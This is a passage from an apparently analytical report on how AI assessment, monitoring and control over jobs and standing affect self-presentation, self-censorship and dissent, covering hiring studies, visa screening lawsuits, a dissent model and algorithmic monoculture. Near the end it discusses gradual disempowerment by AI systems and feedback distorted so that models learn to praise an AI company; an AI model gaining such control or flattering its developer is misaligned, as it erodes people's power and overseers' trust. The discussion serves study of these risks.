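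Wording may still affect belief in the long run. If assistants rarely produce an objection, it could eventually occur to fewer people, as happens with unvoiced objections in Kuran's theory. To detect this, researchers would have to ask comparable groups the same questions in private over several years and see whether their answers grew more alike along with their writing. They would also need groups that used AI much less, because news, schooling and political campaigns can also make opinions converge.

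## How people present themselves when an AI system judges them

AI systems can influence people by showing them an argument, a suggested sentence or a majority's opinion, but also just by evaluating them. Job applicants who learn that software will score their answers may describe themselves differently, even if they don't know what the software rewards. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, call this the AI assessment effect.

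People may have good reason to please an AI system that assesses them, even if they are certain it has no feelings, because its assessment can lose them a job. Deutsch and Gerard's doubt that a machine could exert normative influence makes sense for a measuring instrument, but less so for a system like this.

### Guessing what the assessor wants

Goergen and colleagues ran 12 studies with 13,342 participants. In one, 513 people imagined applying to a fictional college that would assess how they approached a task. A random half expected an AI to assess them and the rest expected a person, but nobody learned what the task was or what the assessor was looking for. Participants then rated statements such as "I would figure things out logically" on a seven-point scale. Those who expected an AI described their approach as more analytical (6.00 versus 5.59) and less intuitive (4.20 versus 4.82)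 than those who expected a person.

They were also much more likely to think the assessor valued analytical qualities over intuitive ones (5.79 versus 4.19). Nothing in the instructions supported this belief, and it may be wrong, since an employer could just as well use AI to look for warmth or imagination.

In a larger study of 1,166 people, recruited to match the US population by age, gender and ethnicity, the standardised difference was 0.30. This means that a randomly chosen person expecting an AI to judge them would give a more analytical self-description than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 58% of the time. The effect was stronger among younger people but did not depend significantly on how much participants knew about AI or how they felt about it.

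People also adapt to human assessors. In another study, participants who expected no assessment described themselves with an average analytical score of 5.42, compared with 5.60 for those who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for those who expected an AI. If the first score is closest to how people normally see themselves, expecting an AI shifted their descriptions more than twice as much as expecting a human did.

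The 1,138 participants in that study described themselves again at least four days later, some for a different assessor. Those who changed assessors described themselves as more analytical to the AI (6.00) than to the human (5.52), whichever came first. If the AI had made people see themselves as more analytical, they would have had little reason to change back for a human assessor. The difference therefore looks more like compliance, a change in what people say, than conversion, a change in what they believe.

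Small changes of this kind can affect who gets a job. Goergen and colleagues calculated that if an employer accepted only people who scored above 6, 27% of participants would qualify under AI assessment but not under human assessment. This figure probably overstates the effect, because people rarely answer a questionnaire exactly the same way twice, and some would cross the threshold even with the same assessor.

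In four further experiments, participants had to make a choice. They ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. In the first of these experiments, the ranking decided whether they could join an exclusive pool of research participants. The researchers added up the positions of the four analytical attributes, so the total could range from 10 (all four at the top) to 26 (all four at the bottom). Moving one analytical attribute up two places lowers the total by 2. The table shows the median totals, with lower numbers meaning a more analytical self-description:

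| Extra condition in the experiment | AI assessor | Human assessor | Extra condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 18 | |
| AI assessor, after participants wrote why their expectations of it might be wrong | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| AI assessor, after participants wrote why it might also consider emotion and intuition | 19 | 20 | 21 |
| AI assessor in the early stages, human making the final decision | 18 | 20 | 19 |

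The effect disappeared when participants questioned their expectations of the AI. Participants who thought of a reason why the AI might consider intuition presented themselves as more intuitive than people with a human assessor did. Both exercises changed participants' guesses about what the algorithm rewarded without giving them any information about it.

Some employers assure applicants that a human makes the final decision. This assurance roughly halved the effect of AI assessment on how applicants presented themselves. It makes sense that some effect remained, because applicants still have to get past the AI before a human considers them.

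The evidence from real job applications is weaker. Goergen and colleagues advertised the same event-planning job twice on the freelancing site Upwork, once with an AI assessor and once with a human one. The 278 applicants rated themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical), averaging 4.41 for the AI assessor and 4.02 for the human. However, the researchers could not fully randomise who saw which advertisement, and they told applicants to describe themselves in a way that would convince the assessor. In a separate survey of 1,421 people who had taken a recruitment company's game-based test, those who suspected that an algorithm was more involved reported adapting their behaviour more, but the correlation was only 0.12.

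These studies measured how people described their way of thinking, and none asked about political or moral opinions. The closest result is from an exploratory analysis, where people who expected an AI to judge them said they would give less weight to ethical and social considerations. Applicants who thought an AI favoured a political view might adapt similarly, but they might also resist more, because misstating a conviction probably bothers people more than exaggerating how logical they are.

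### Teaching a future AI

People may also change their behaviour when an AI system will learn from it. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) tested this in five studies with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects it. If the second player rejects the split, neither gets anything, so someone who turns down $2 out of $10 gives up $2 to deny the proposer $8.

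Participants decided whether to accept splits proposed by people or by an AI, and some learned that their choices would train an AI to make proposals. Those who did were more willing to reject unfair splits, even when they would not benefit from the AI's training themselves. They played more fairly in the sense of insisting on fairness at their own expense, not of being more generous.

The AI learned from choices that people would not otherwise have made. Participants who had trained it kept rejecting unfair splits in a later session, when their choices no longer trained anything. Treiman and colleagues interpret this as a habit. Participants may instead have wanted to stay consistent with their earlier choices, as Deutsch and Gerard's subjects did once they had written down an answer.

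These players seem to have wanted to set a good example for the AI, which could not reward or punish them. A job applicant instead wants a good result from the system as it is.

Surveys about politeness to chatbots are weak evidence that people already try to please AI systems that might one day have power over them, though they are sometimes taken as a sign of this. In one survey, 12% gave fear of a future AI uprising as their reason for being polite. Some respondents may have been joking. Saying "please" takes no effort, so they may have been polite out of habit and chosen an amusing explanation that the questionnaire offered. People who treat computers as social actors, as Nass proposed, would be polite even without fear. The survey also can't show whether the same people would be ruder if they were not afraid.

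Researchers could tell a random half of a chatbot's users that it keeps a permanent record of how they treat it, and tell the other half that it deletes every conversation. If the first half wrote more politely, it would be more plausible that people are polite to chatbots because they fear later consequences. Even so, users can be polite in tone and still disagree with everything a chatbot tells them.

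### Algorithmic monitoring and criticism

Some systems assess people continuously, for example by analysing employees' calls or watching students through a webcam during an exam. In *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, Schlund and Zitek (2024) quote a student who feared that exam software would misinterpret ordinary movements: "I try to become like a mannequin during tests now". Like the applicants who stressed their analytical side, the student adapted to what they guessed the system would penalise.

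Schlund and Zitek ran four experiments on how people respond to such monitoring. In one, 157 university students met on Zoom and brainstormed themes for an amusement park in groups. Some believed an AI was monitoring them, and others believed a research assistant was. After three minutes, every group received the same complaint that it was not producing enough ideas. The students then worked alone on attractions for their park and gave feedback on the study.

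Students with the supposed AI monitor were more likely than those with the human monitor to criticise the monitoring in their feedback (31% compared with 7%), and they came up with fewer ideas on their own (6.1 compared with 8.4).

In the earlier experiment, the AI monitor stayed in the video call throughout and sent its complaint in writing, whereas the research assistant left and came back to deliver it aloud. Schlund and Zitek removed these differences in an experiment with 117 people. Seven of the 60 participants with the AI monitor criticised the monitoring, and none of the 57 with the human monitor did. Participants with the AI monitor again produced fewer ideas (6.2, compared with 7.7).

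The researchers explain the criticism as resistance. People felt less free under the AI, perhaps because they expected a human to understand them and make allowances, and they complained to regain some control. Participants' ratings of their own freedom fit this explanation but did not account for the drop in ideas, which stress or distraction may have caused.

Self-censorship could also explain why so few people criticised the human monitor. Participants may have disliked both monitors equally but not wanted to be rude about a research assistant who might read their comments, whereas a machine cannot take offence. If so, the difference arose because normative pressure reduced criticism of the human, not because the AI made people more critical. It would help to test this by having participants rate the monitoring anonymously, with a promise that the assistant would never see their answers.

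The participants were students whom the monitor could not dismiss, so they were free to complain. An employee who criticises a monitoring system to their manager takes a bigger risk, and the experiments did not measure whether monitored employees speak up about pay, safety or their managers. Resistance can also be hidden, because someone who tries to "game" a monitoring system may look obedient. When 107 people recalled being monitored by an AI and by a person, they reported a stronger wish to resist the AI (3.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.9), and gaming the system was one of the forms of resistance they rated.

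The purpose of monitoring also matters. In the last experiment, 814 people imagined working in a call centre where either an AI or a person analysed a sample of their calls. When the aim was to evaluate them, people felt less free under the AI than under a person. They were also slightly more inclined to quit, but that difference was not statistically significant. When the aim was to give them feedback for their development, neither difference appeared.

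### When people tell a machine more

Some people are more open with a machine than with a person. In a 2014 experiment by Gale Lucas and colleagues, an interviewer on a screen asked participants about their health and feelings. Some participants believed a computer controlled the interviewer, and others believed a person did. Those who believed it was a computer reported being less afraid to disclose things about themselves and trying less hard to make a good impression. Observers also rated them as more willing to disclose.

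Schlund and Zitek cite a related study by Raveendhran and Fast, which found that people were more accepting of devices that tracked their behaviour, and felt freer when tracked, if only an algorithm analysed the data and gave feedback than if a human gave the feedback. This finding is about accepting surveillance, not about honesty.

These results are compatible with the AI assessment effect. People often hide things because they are embarrassed or fear what the listener will think. A computer that only listens removes that reason, but people have a different reason to be careful when it decides whether they get a job or a loan. An applicant might tell a health chatbot about their depression and conceal it from an AI recruiter, even if both run on the same model.

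In a 2025 field experiment, Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned about 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between them. When applicants could choose, 78% picked the AI. The AI interviews drew out more information relevant to hiring, perhaps because applicants felt more at ease or because the AI asked its questions more consistently, and they led to 12% more job offers. This is good evidence that an AI interviewer doesn't necessarily make people guarded. But human recruiters evaluated all the interviews, so the experiment doesn't show how applicants behave when an AI also makes the decision.

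Goergen and colleagues cite studies by Suen and Hung in which AI could increase or decrease lying and exaggeration in interviews, depending on how the system presented itself, how much it explained, and whether a human interviewer took part.

### Screening visa holders' posts

The United States government checks the social media posts of many foreigners who apply for visas or other immigration benefits, and it has revoked the visas of people over what they said. The consequences are much harsher than in a job application, since a disapproved opinion can lead to detention and deportation. The State Department told Lewis (*Labour unions sue US over monitoring social media of visa holders*, 2025) that the country has no obligation to admit foreigners who commit acts of hate or incite violence, and that it would continue to revoke the visas of people who endanger citizens.

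In UAW's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026), three American labour unions accuse the government of using AI to find and punish opinions it dislikes. They cite a March 2025 news report, based on senior State Department officials, of "AI-assisted reviews" of tens of thousands of student visa holders' accounts. They also list contracts for monitoring software. The maker of one product says it can track emotional shifts in a person's posts and estimate how much risk the person poses.

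A contract shows that an agency bought a tool, and the maker's advertising shows what the tool is supposed to do, but neither shows that software selected any particular person for arrest. The officials' testimony that the unions quote describes work done by people. Senior officials gave a team of analysts thousands of names. The analysts searched public sources, including social media, and wrote reports evaluating individual people. One report concluded that Badar Khan Suri, a researcher at Georgetown University, "appears to post pro-Palestinian content." The State Department revoked his visa, and immigration agents arrested him outside his home.

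The unions argue that the government could not review millions of people by hand. In *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, government lawyers Clayton and Jude (2026) dispute that there is a single programme of that size. They say the unions have combined separate actions by agencies that use different technologies for different purposes, and that no surveillance technology or screening programme identified the three permanent residents whose cases the unions describe. One immigration agency reported 12,502 social media checks in the 2025 fiscal year, or about 50 per working day, a workload people could handle without AI. But that figure covers only one agency, and the State Department has since extended its screening to more types of visa.

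To show that people were censoring themselves, the unions surveyed their members. Clayton and Jude summarise the results:

| Union | Respondents who knew of the monitoring | Of these, changed their social media activity | Respondents who were not US citizens | Of these, changed their social media activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Auto Workers (UAW) | 770 | 471 (61%) | 257 | 217 (84%) |
| Communications Workers of America | 126 | 41 (33%) | 9 | 4 (44%) |
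| American Federation of Teachers | 1,008 | 332 (33%) | 54 | 43 (80%) |

Most of the changes concerned criticism of the Trump administration or Israel, or support for Palestinians. Some members also attended fewer protests and union meetings. Of the teachers' union members who had changed their activity, 122 said they were worried about international students they knew, so the fear also affected people who faced less risk themselves.

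These percentages are probably too high for union members in general. The teachers' union has 1.8 million members but received only 1,655 responses, and people who had already deleted posts had more reason to answer. The unions were also collecting evidence for a lawsuit, and respondents may have known which answers would help. Still, 264 of the 320 noncitizens who responded reported changing what they did online. That is a considerable number of people even if they are unusual, and researchers would struggle to find them in an ordinary survey because those most afraid of the government have the least reason to identify themselves.

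The surveys can't isolate the effect of AI. Respondents knew about arrests, public threats from officials and news reports as well as automated monitoring, and many might have deleted their posts even if they had thought that only human officials would read them. An experiment could test this by asking noncitizens what they would post if an AI, a human official or nobody were going to check it. Belief in AI monitoring could matter even if the government used it little, because people who think software reads everything can't expect their posts to be overlooked among everyone else's.

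Penney's theory would predict a strong chilling effect here, because the threat is personal, the rules are unclear and the observer is powerful. It would also predict that people turn to conventional speech more often than to silence. The visa rules could encourage conventional speech, because silence has become risky too. A State Department cable of May 2025 told officials screening visitors to Harvard University to consider whether having private accounts or no online presence suggested evasiveness. A cautious student might therefore keep a public account and fill it with holiday photographs. The surveys recorded deleted posts and restricted accounts, but they give no count of harmless posts made in their place.

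There is little reason to think that anyone's beliefs changed. People who delete criticism because they fear deportation presumably still agree with it, and deleting it may even remind them how strongly they feel. Researchers could find out only by questioning these people in private and convincing them that the conversation really was private.

On October 1, 2026, Judge Alvin Hellerstein ruled that the unions' case could go forward despite the government's attempt to end it, according to EFF (2026), a digital rights group that represents the unions. Clough (2026) reports in *Feds Can't Ax Unions' Suit Over AI Monitoring Of Noncitizens* that the judge found immigration law does not bar the case because the unions aren't challenging any individual's deportation proceedings. He did not decide whether the alleged programme exists in the form the unions describe, or what part AI plays in it.

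In another court, Judge William Young ruled on a related policy in September 2025, after a trial in a case brought by two associations of academics. He found that officials had pursued a policy of arresting and deporting noncitizen students and faculty who took part in pro-Palestinian protest. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, which represents the associations, the court also found that the policy's purpose was to discourage such speech. Associated Press' *Judge warns Trump administration from changing plaintiffs immigration status* (2026) reports that government witnesses acknowledged the campaign had targeted more than 5,000 protesters, and that academics testified that fear had led some of them to stop their activism. That testimony is stronger evidence of self-censorship than an anonymous survey, since opposing lawyers could question the witnesses, but it comes from far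 fewer people.

In January 2026, Young declared the policy unconstitutional and set it aside. The dispute then moved to a federal appeals court, where the government filed a further brief on October 29, 2026, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Government's Response and Reply* (2026). Young's findings concern the government's treatment of protesters and do not establish how much of the screening AI performed. The unions' case is more likely to show this, if it reaches the stage where the government must disclose how it used the software it bought.

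## What could happen if AI systems controlled livelihoods and social standing

The visa holders who deleted their posts feared a government that could deport them. Few people have anything comparable to fear from an AI system itself. A chatbot can't dismiss a user who disagrees with it, and an automated hiring test usually affects one application at a time. AI systems would have far more power over people if they also decided who gets loans, benefits, promotions and a public audience. No such society exists yet, so any forecast depends on its assumptions. People would have a strong reason to hide their opinions if all four of these were true:

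1. AI systems decide, or largely determine, who gets jobs, income and public attention.
2. The systems can read or guess much of what people think.
3. People believe that their opinions affect the decisions.
4. People who receive a bad decision can't easily go elsewhere.

The other conditions would have little effect on what people say unless people believed that their opinions affected how the AI system treated them. If an AI system controlled every job but everyone knew that it ignored politics, nobody would need to change what they say about politics. A mistaken belief would be enough, however, since job applicants already adapt their behavior to what they think an AI assessor will rate highly.

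### Institutions that use AI and AI systems that decide

Suppose a company uses AI to rank its staff, and managers choose the criteria and can overrule the result. Employees who keep quiet are afraid of the managers, and the AI only helps the managers notice more. Now suppose the company tells an AI system to build a productive team and lets it decide whom to promote. The system might treat complaints as a sign of low commitment, and employees would have nobody to persuade to change that rule, because no manager chose it or knows about it.

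US visa screening is an example of an institution acting through AI. The Intercept (2025) reports that the government has repeatedly said it uses AI in its continuous vetting of every visa holder, but officials decide which opinions to punish.

Some hiring software falls between the two cases. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied pymetrics, a company that assesses applicants with online games. An employer picks at least 50 current employees as good examples, and the software learns how their play differs from that of random people in pymetrics's database. But nobody chooses which features of the play will count. Applicants the software does not recommend are unlikely to reach a human recruiter.

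### Kinds of power

In 1959, the social psychologists John French and Bertram Raven distinguished five bases of power, which are reasons why one party can get another to go along with it. AI systems already have some of them:

| Basis of power | Why people go along | What AI systems have now | What control over livelihoods would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | They hope to gain something | Little beyond praise | Jobs, pay and visibility |
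| Coercion | They fear punishment | Little, except where institutions use AI to screen people | Dismissal, refused loans and bans |
| Legitimacy | They accept the other's right to decide | Little, though a few users ask a chatbot's permission | An official role, such as examiner or judge |
| Expertise | They think the other knows better | A good deal, since many users treat chatbots as experts | Perhaps more, if the decisions seem to work |
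| Identification | They feel close to the other or want to resemble it | Some, among users attached to a chatbot | Probably little |

Raven later added information as a source of power, meaning the content of an argument regardless of who makes it. Most experiments on AI advice and persuasion study information and expertise, which can influence people even when nobody is watching. Reward and coercion work only if someone checks what people do, so giving AI systems the power to reward and coerce would mainly increase compliance.

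Some of this compliance could become conversion if people see the AI system as legitimate and expert. An employee who loses a promotion after criticising a plan may simply resent a manager's decision, but may start to wonder whether the criticism was wrong if an AI system they respect gives "poor judgement" as the reason.

### A model of dissent and punishment

*Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest, 2025) uses a mathematical model to study how people respond to an authority that punishes dissent, such as a government, an employer or a social media platform. Each person has a desired dissent δ, from 0 to 1, which is how much they would express if it were safe. Their boldness β is how much they value speaking as they wish compared with avoiding punishment.

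The authority's tolerance τ is the highest level of dissent it leaves unpunished, its surveillance ν is the chance that it notices even the mildest dissent, and its severity ψ is the size of the penalty. More extreme dissent is easier to notice, so the authority sees dissent of level a with probability ν + (1 − ν)a.

Under uniform punishment, everyone whom the authority catches above its tolerance receives the same penalty. A person who wants to go beyond the tolerance then has two sensible options, which are to say everything they want or to hold back to exactly τ. Speaking fully gives them an extra benefit of β(δ − τ) and an expected penalty of ψ[ν + (1 − ν)δ]. The benefit is larger when

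δ > (βτ + νψ) / [β − (1 − ν)ψ]

provided that the bottom of the fraction is positive. If it isn't, nobody defies the authority.

With a tolerance of 0.2, surveillance of 0.5, severity of 1 and boldness of 2, the limit is (0.4 + 0.5) / (2 − 0.5) = 0.6. Someone with a desired dissent of 0.5 would gain 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 by speaking fully but expects a penalty of 0.75, so they hold back. Someone at 0.8 would gain 1.2 and expects a penalty of 0.9, so they speak fully. People at or below 0.2 can say what they want without risk. Daymude and colleagues call them compliant, although they are not hiding anything.

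The table shows what happens when the authority changes one setting at a time and when it uses proportional punishment, in which the penalty grows with the distance above the tolerance. Boldness is 2 throughout.

| Punishment | Tolerance | Surveillance | Severity | Who self-censors | Who defies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 to 0.6 | Above 0.6 |
| Uniform | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 to 0.7 | Above 0.7 |
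| Uniform | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.6 | Everyone above 0.2 | Nobody |
| Uniform | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 to 0.33 | Above 0.33 |
| Proportional | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | Nobody | Everyone above 0.2 |
| Proportional | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2 | Above 0.6 (they hold back to 0.6) | 0.2 to 0.6 |

Perfect surveillance makes little difference here because the authority already noticed most outspoken people. It always notices someone with the maximum dissent of 1, so watching more closely can't deter that person. Deterring them requires a more severe penalty, of at least β(1 − τ), which is 1.6 in this example.

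Zero tolerance produces more defiance because holding back then means giving up all criticism. The person at 0.5 settles for mild criticism when the tolerance is 0.2 but expresses their full criticism when it is 0. An employer that allows gentle complaints may therefore hear serious criticism less often than one that forbids all complaints.

Uniform punishment silences people with moderate objections but not the most discontented. Under proportional punishment, people with moderate objections speak and the most discontented hold back, because a small violation is unlikely to attract attention and is punished lightly if it does. A rejected application or a permanent ban resembles uniform punishment, while a reputation score that falls a little with each critical post is closer to proportional punishment. If surveillance is perfect and the severity of proportional punishment exceeds people's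 boldness, everyone who wants to express more dissent than is tolerated expresses only the tolerated amount.

### An authority that learns

Daymude and colleagues also let the authority adjust its settings over time. It tries to minimise the sum of the dissent it hears and the punishment it hands out, since punishing people takes resources. In each round, which represents days or weeks, it changes one setting slightly at random and keeps the change if this sum falls.

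In one simulation with 100,000 people, the authority at first tolerates little dissent, but it can't keep punishing almost everybody. It becomes more lenient until, after about 250 rounds, it permits all dissent. Then it gradually lowers its tolerance again while increasing surveillance and the severity of punishment. The most outspoken people tone down their dissent a little to stay within the limit, and then a little more each time the limit falls. By round 5,000, people express almost no dissent, and the authority has hardly anyone left to punish.

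In this model, an authority can always silence everyone by tolerating no dissent, detecting all of it and threatening a penalty severe enough to deter even the boldest person. But an authority that starts with moderate settings may never reach that policy. If a population with a moderate wish to dissent is bold enough on average, the authority almost always ends up tolerating nearly everything. Daymude and colleagues conclude that people's willingness to keep speaking early on can deter the authority from going further.

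Several of the model's assumptions fit AI poorly. The authority is lenient at first because punishing people takes resources, but software can reject an application or hide a post using almost none. If punishment took no resources, the authority would have no reason to tolerate dissent at first. It might still lose a good employee, for example, by punishing them, but the model does not include such losses separately.

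People in the model also know what the authority punishes. The results still hold if they misjudge its exact settings, but someone facing an AI evaluator may be wrong about which opinions it penalises. The evaluator could have learned to penalise an opinion as a side effect of predicting something else, rather than to reduce dissent.

People in the model can say less than they think, but they can't say the opposite or pretend to be enthusiastic. The authority offers no rewards, so people gain nothing from flattery. Each person also decides alone, with a fixed opinion, so the model leaves out the cascades in Kuran's theory of preference falsification. Daymude and colleagues' preliminary work with social networks suggests that if people simply drift toward their neighbours' views, a small, bold minority is not enough to start widespread defiance.

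### Cheap monitoring and false alarms

AI makes it practical to read what millions of people write. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, writes that human reviewers in China could not keep up with more than a billion internet users. Software can now block a message before anyone reads it, so private chats on services that use it offer little protection. One WeChat user sent a colleague a joke about the Chinese leader Xi Jinping and immortality. The message appeared on the user's computer but vanished from their phone, and the colleague never received it.

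Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that monitoring everyone produces too many false alarms. Suppose a system that is 99% accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real opponents. It will probably catch nearly all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. Officials can investigate everyone flagged, which is very expensive and causes a lot of public anger, or they can ignore most of the alerts. Better software reduces false alarms but can't remove the trade-off between punishing innocent people and missing real opponents.

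False alarms also make self-censorship less useful. Suppose the authority in the worked example wrongly punishes 20% of the people who stay within its tolerance. People who hold back now face an expected penalty of 0.2, so they benefit less from doing so, and the upper limit for self-censorship falls from 0.6 to about 0.47.

But false alarms make up a much smaller share of the people flagged when the disapproved opinion is common. If 400 of a company's 1,000 employees support a union, a system that is 99% accurate will flag about 396 of them and only six others. Employers and platforms are more likely to care about common opinions like this than about one dissident in 100,000 people, so false alarms may protect ordinary critics less than they protect secret revolutionaries.

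People who think an AI system sees everything will censor themselves even if it doesn't. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. The bluff weakens when people see the system fail. In 2022, officials in the Chinese province of Henan reportedly turned the COVID-19 health codes of bank customers red to stop them travelling to a protest, which showed that the codes did not only measure health. Seeing such abuse may make people trust the system less but still fear the officials who control it.

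### When the system guesses

Staying silent protects people only if the evaluator can't work out what they think. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could tell Republicans from Democrats by their online posts. The study used posts from a debating site and from about 2,000 Reddit users, and separated political posts from those on subjects such as sport, music and health.

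The models' F1 scores combine the share of a group's members that a model found with how often it was right when it named that group. Random guessing would score 0.5. Using only non-political Reddit posts, GPT-4o scored 0.80 when it relied on the posts it was most confident about. It scored 0.69 on the debating site. The models relied partly on cultural references that have become political, such as Tesla and Taylor Swift.

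The Reddit users were probably easier to classify than most people, because the researchers chose them for their popularity in partisan communities. Identifying someone's party is also easier than guessing what they think of a particular employer or policy. But GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may well do better.

If people learned that a system could guess their opinions, some would see no point in hiding them and would speak more freely. Others, who thought they could still influence the guess, would hide more and stop mentioning music, hobbies or friends that might give them away. People with the approved opinion would also have reason to fear being misclassified, and could protect themselves by stating that opinion loudly and often. Conformist speech could therefore increase even if staying silent no longer hid what people thought.

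### One evaluator for every employer

An employee who upsets one manager can look for another job. Finding one is harder if every employer uses the same evaluator, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture. Bommasani and colleagues studied it using about 4.2 million applications that pymetrics screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022.

On average, the software declined to recommend 42% of applications. If that rate applied independently to each application, about one in 6,000 people who applied for ten positions would get no recommendations. The actual figure was 4%. The comparison is rough, because people who apply ten times may differ from other applicants or choose more competitive jobs, but Bommasani and colleagues also found more complete rejections than chance would produce. Some employers shared a model, and the company reused an applicant's game results for up to 330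 days, so one bad session could affect several applications.

When the researchers ran all the models on all the applicants, each applicant got a recommendation from at least one model. But to bring the share rejected everywhere below 0.1%, applicants would need to submit 25 applications each, compared with ten if the decisions were independent.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that a shared algorithm need not leave more people without work. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will miss out however employers choose. Someone who ranks second at one company can rank first at the next, once the top candidate has taken a job. With three candidates, two jobs and effectively random rankings, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of being left out, whether or not the two companies share an algorithm.

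This is a good answer to the claim that monoculture increases unemployment, but it doesn't remove the pressure on speech. Suppose there are ten employers, and each evaluator has a 10% chance of rejecting candidates who express a certain opinion. With ten independent evaluators, a candidate who expresses it loses one employer on average and will almost certainly keep some of the others. With a single shared evaluator, the average is the same, but the candidate has a 10% chance of losing all ten. Someone with children to support might accept the first risk but keep quiet to avoid the second.

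A shared evaluator could also make people freer to express an opinion. If everyone learned that it ignored the opinion, they could express it to all ten employers. With separate evaluators, they would have to learn this about each one. The effect of a shared evaluator on speech therefore depends on what it penalises and whether people can find out.

Hedden and Raghavan's argument also applies less well to social standing, because the number of places isn't fixed. A platform can ban any number of users, and a lender can refuse any number of loans, without having to choose somebody else instead.

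### Silence that distorts feedback

Yang argues in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that self-censorship also creates an "authoritarian data problem", in which repression leaves less useful information for training AI, so the AI becomes worse at censorship. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, describes Yang's test, which used 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform, and a Chinese company's model for detecting sensitive content. Adding more censored posts hardly improved the model's accuracy, because people had already removed the kind of language it needed to recognise. Adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people wrote more freely, improved it significantly.

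When people hide their opinions, it is a weakness for a censor, but it could be dangerous for people who need an AI system to understand what they want. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and they also need honest complaints to notice when a system behaves badly. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer an answer that criticises an AI company, and 40 prefer one that praises it. If 25 of those 60 fear the company and choose the praise instead, the ratings favour praise by 65 to 35. A model trained on them will learn to praise the company, although most raters prefer criticism. Its users will then read less criticism, and the next raters may think that critical answers are unusual.

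Nobody has shown that fear distorts ratings in this way, but two studies suggest that developers could miss it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many ratings come from people who have no settled opinion or make one up on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority's judgment about whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. These raters were probably unsure rather than afraid. Fear could distort ratings more, because frightened people would all err in the same direction and might do so consistently enough to look like reliable raters.

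In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), people compared pieces of text, and they failed to notice 91% of the times the researcher secretly swapped their choices. When Wu corrupted between a sixth and a third of the ratings used to train reward models, the training signal was half as strong, but accuracy on the usual test barely changed. Replacing human raters with AI may not solve the problem, since AI raters almost always conformed under explicit social pressure.

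For now, a rater who works anonymously for a contractor has little to fear from the model. The problem would be more serious if the model also rated the raters, or if employees had to evaluate software that decided their pay.

### When institutions need people less

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of society without AI suddenly seizing power. Companies serve people reasonably well partly because they need workers and customers, and governments do so partly because they need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI systems did most of the work, these institutions would have less reason to care what people want. Competition would make this shift hard to stop, because a company that insisted on human decisions could lose to one that did not.

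This would also mean that an authority loses less by punishing dissent. A company that dismisses a skilled critic loses the critic's work, and one that dismisses hundreds may have to close. If AI can replace them all by the next morning, the company loses little. In Daymude and colleagues' model, the loss from punishing people is the main restraint on the authority. Strikes would also lose their force, because AI could do the strikers' work.

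Human officials restrain governments too. A police officer can refuse to arrest a protester, and a clerk can overlook a critical remark. Kulveit and colleagues point out that an AI system under a government's control would not refuse an order because of its personal convictions. An AI system with its own discretion might refuse, but citizens could not count on it to share their values.

Replacing lost wages with government payments could create a new dependence on the government. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil revenue, where citizens have less influence because the government doesn't need to tax them. If most people lived on payments from the profits of AI, the government would have economic leverage over them. A law that guaranteed the payments to everyone, whatever they said, would remove much of that leverage, but people would have to trust the government to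 uphold it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios describe how each loss of influence leads to the next but include little about how people would fight back. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects more resistance if AI takes jobs from highly skilled workers, who may be better able to organise. Some people also resist a technology because they feel it threatens their freedom, which psychologists call reactance. Outcomes may also differ between countries with strong protection for workers and those without it.

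These are good reasons to doubt a smooth, worldwide loss of power. They are weaker evidence that resistance would succeed, since Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Strikes and protests also need people who will speak out before it is safe. If employers shared an AI evaluator that could keep someone out of every future job, fewer people would take that risk, and they would find it harder to learn how many others agreed with them. Resistance is therefore most likely to work before AI systems gain much control over people's income.

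### Rivals, private talk and human judges

Employers choose which AI system evaluates applicants, so competition between AI companies would help applicants escape a bad decision only if employers chose systems that judged people differently. But two products from different companies can run on the same underlying model, and even separate pymetrics models agreed more often than they would by chance.

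Private conversations could preserve opinions that people no longer express in public. People could also learn in these conversations that others agree with them, which would make a sudden change more likely if the pressure eased. Where software reads private messages, people can meet in person or use coded language. Chinese protesters held up blank sheets of paper in November 2022, and the government abandoned most of its COVID-19 restrictions the following month. It also had economic reasons to do so, and it later punished some of the protesters. In Iran, women kept defying the dress code despite AI cameras, and surveillance did not prevent the mass protests of January 2026. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the government survived those protests through extreme violence, not technology.

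Machines also seem to exert little normative influence. In the experiment with fictional clinicians, for instance, people gave AI advice slightly less weight than equally accurate human advice. Weak normative influence makes conversion less likely but does little to prevent compliance, because people would still need the job.

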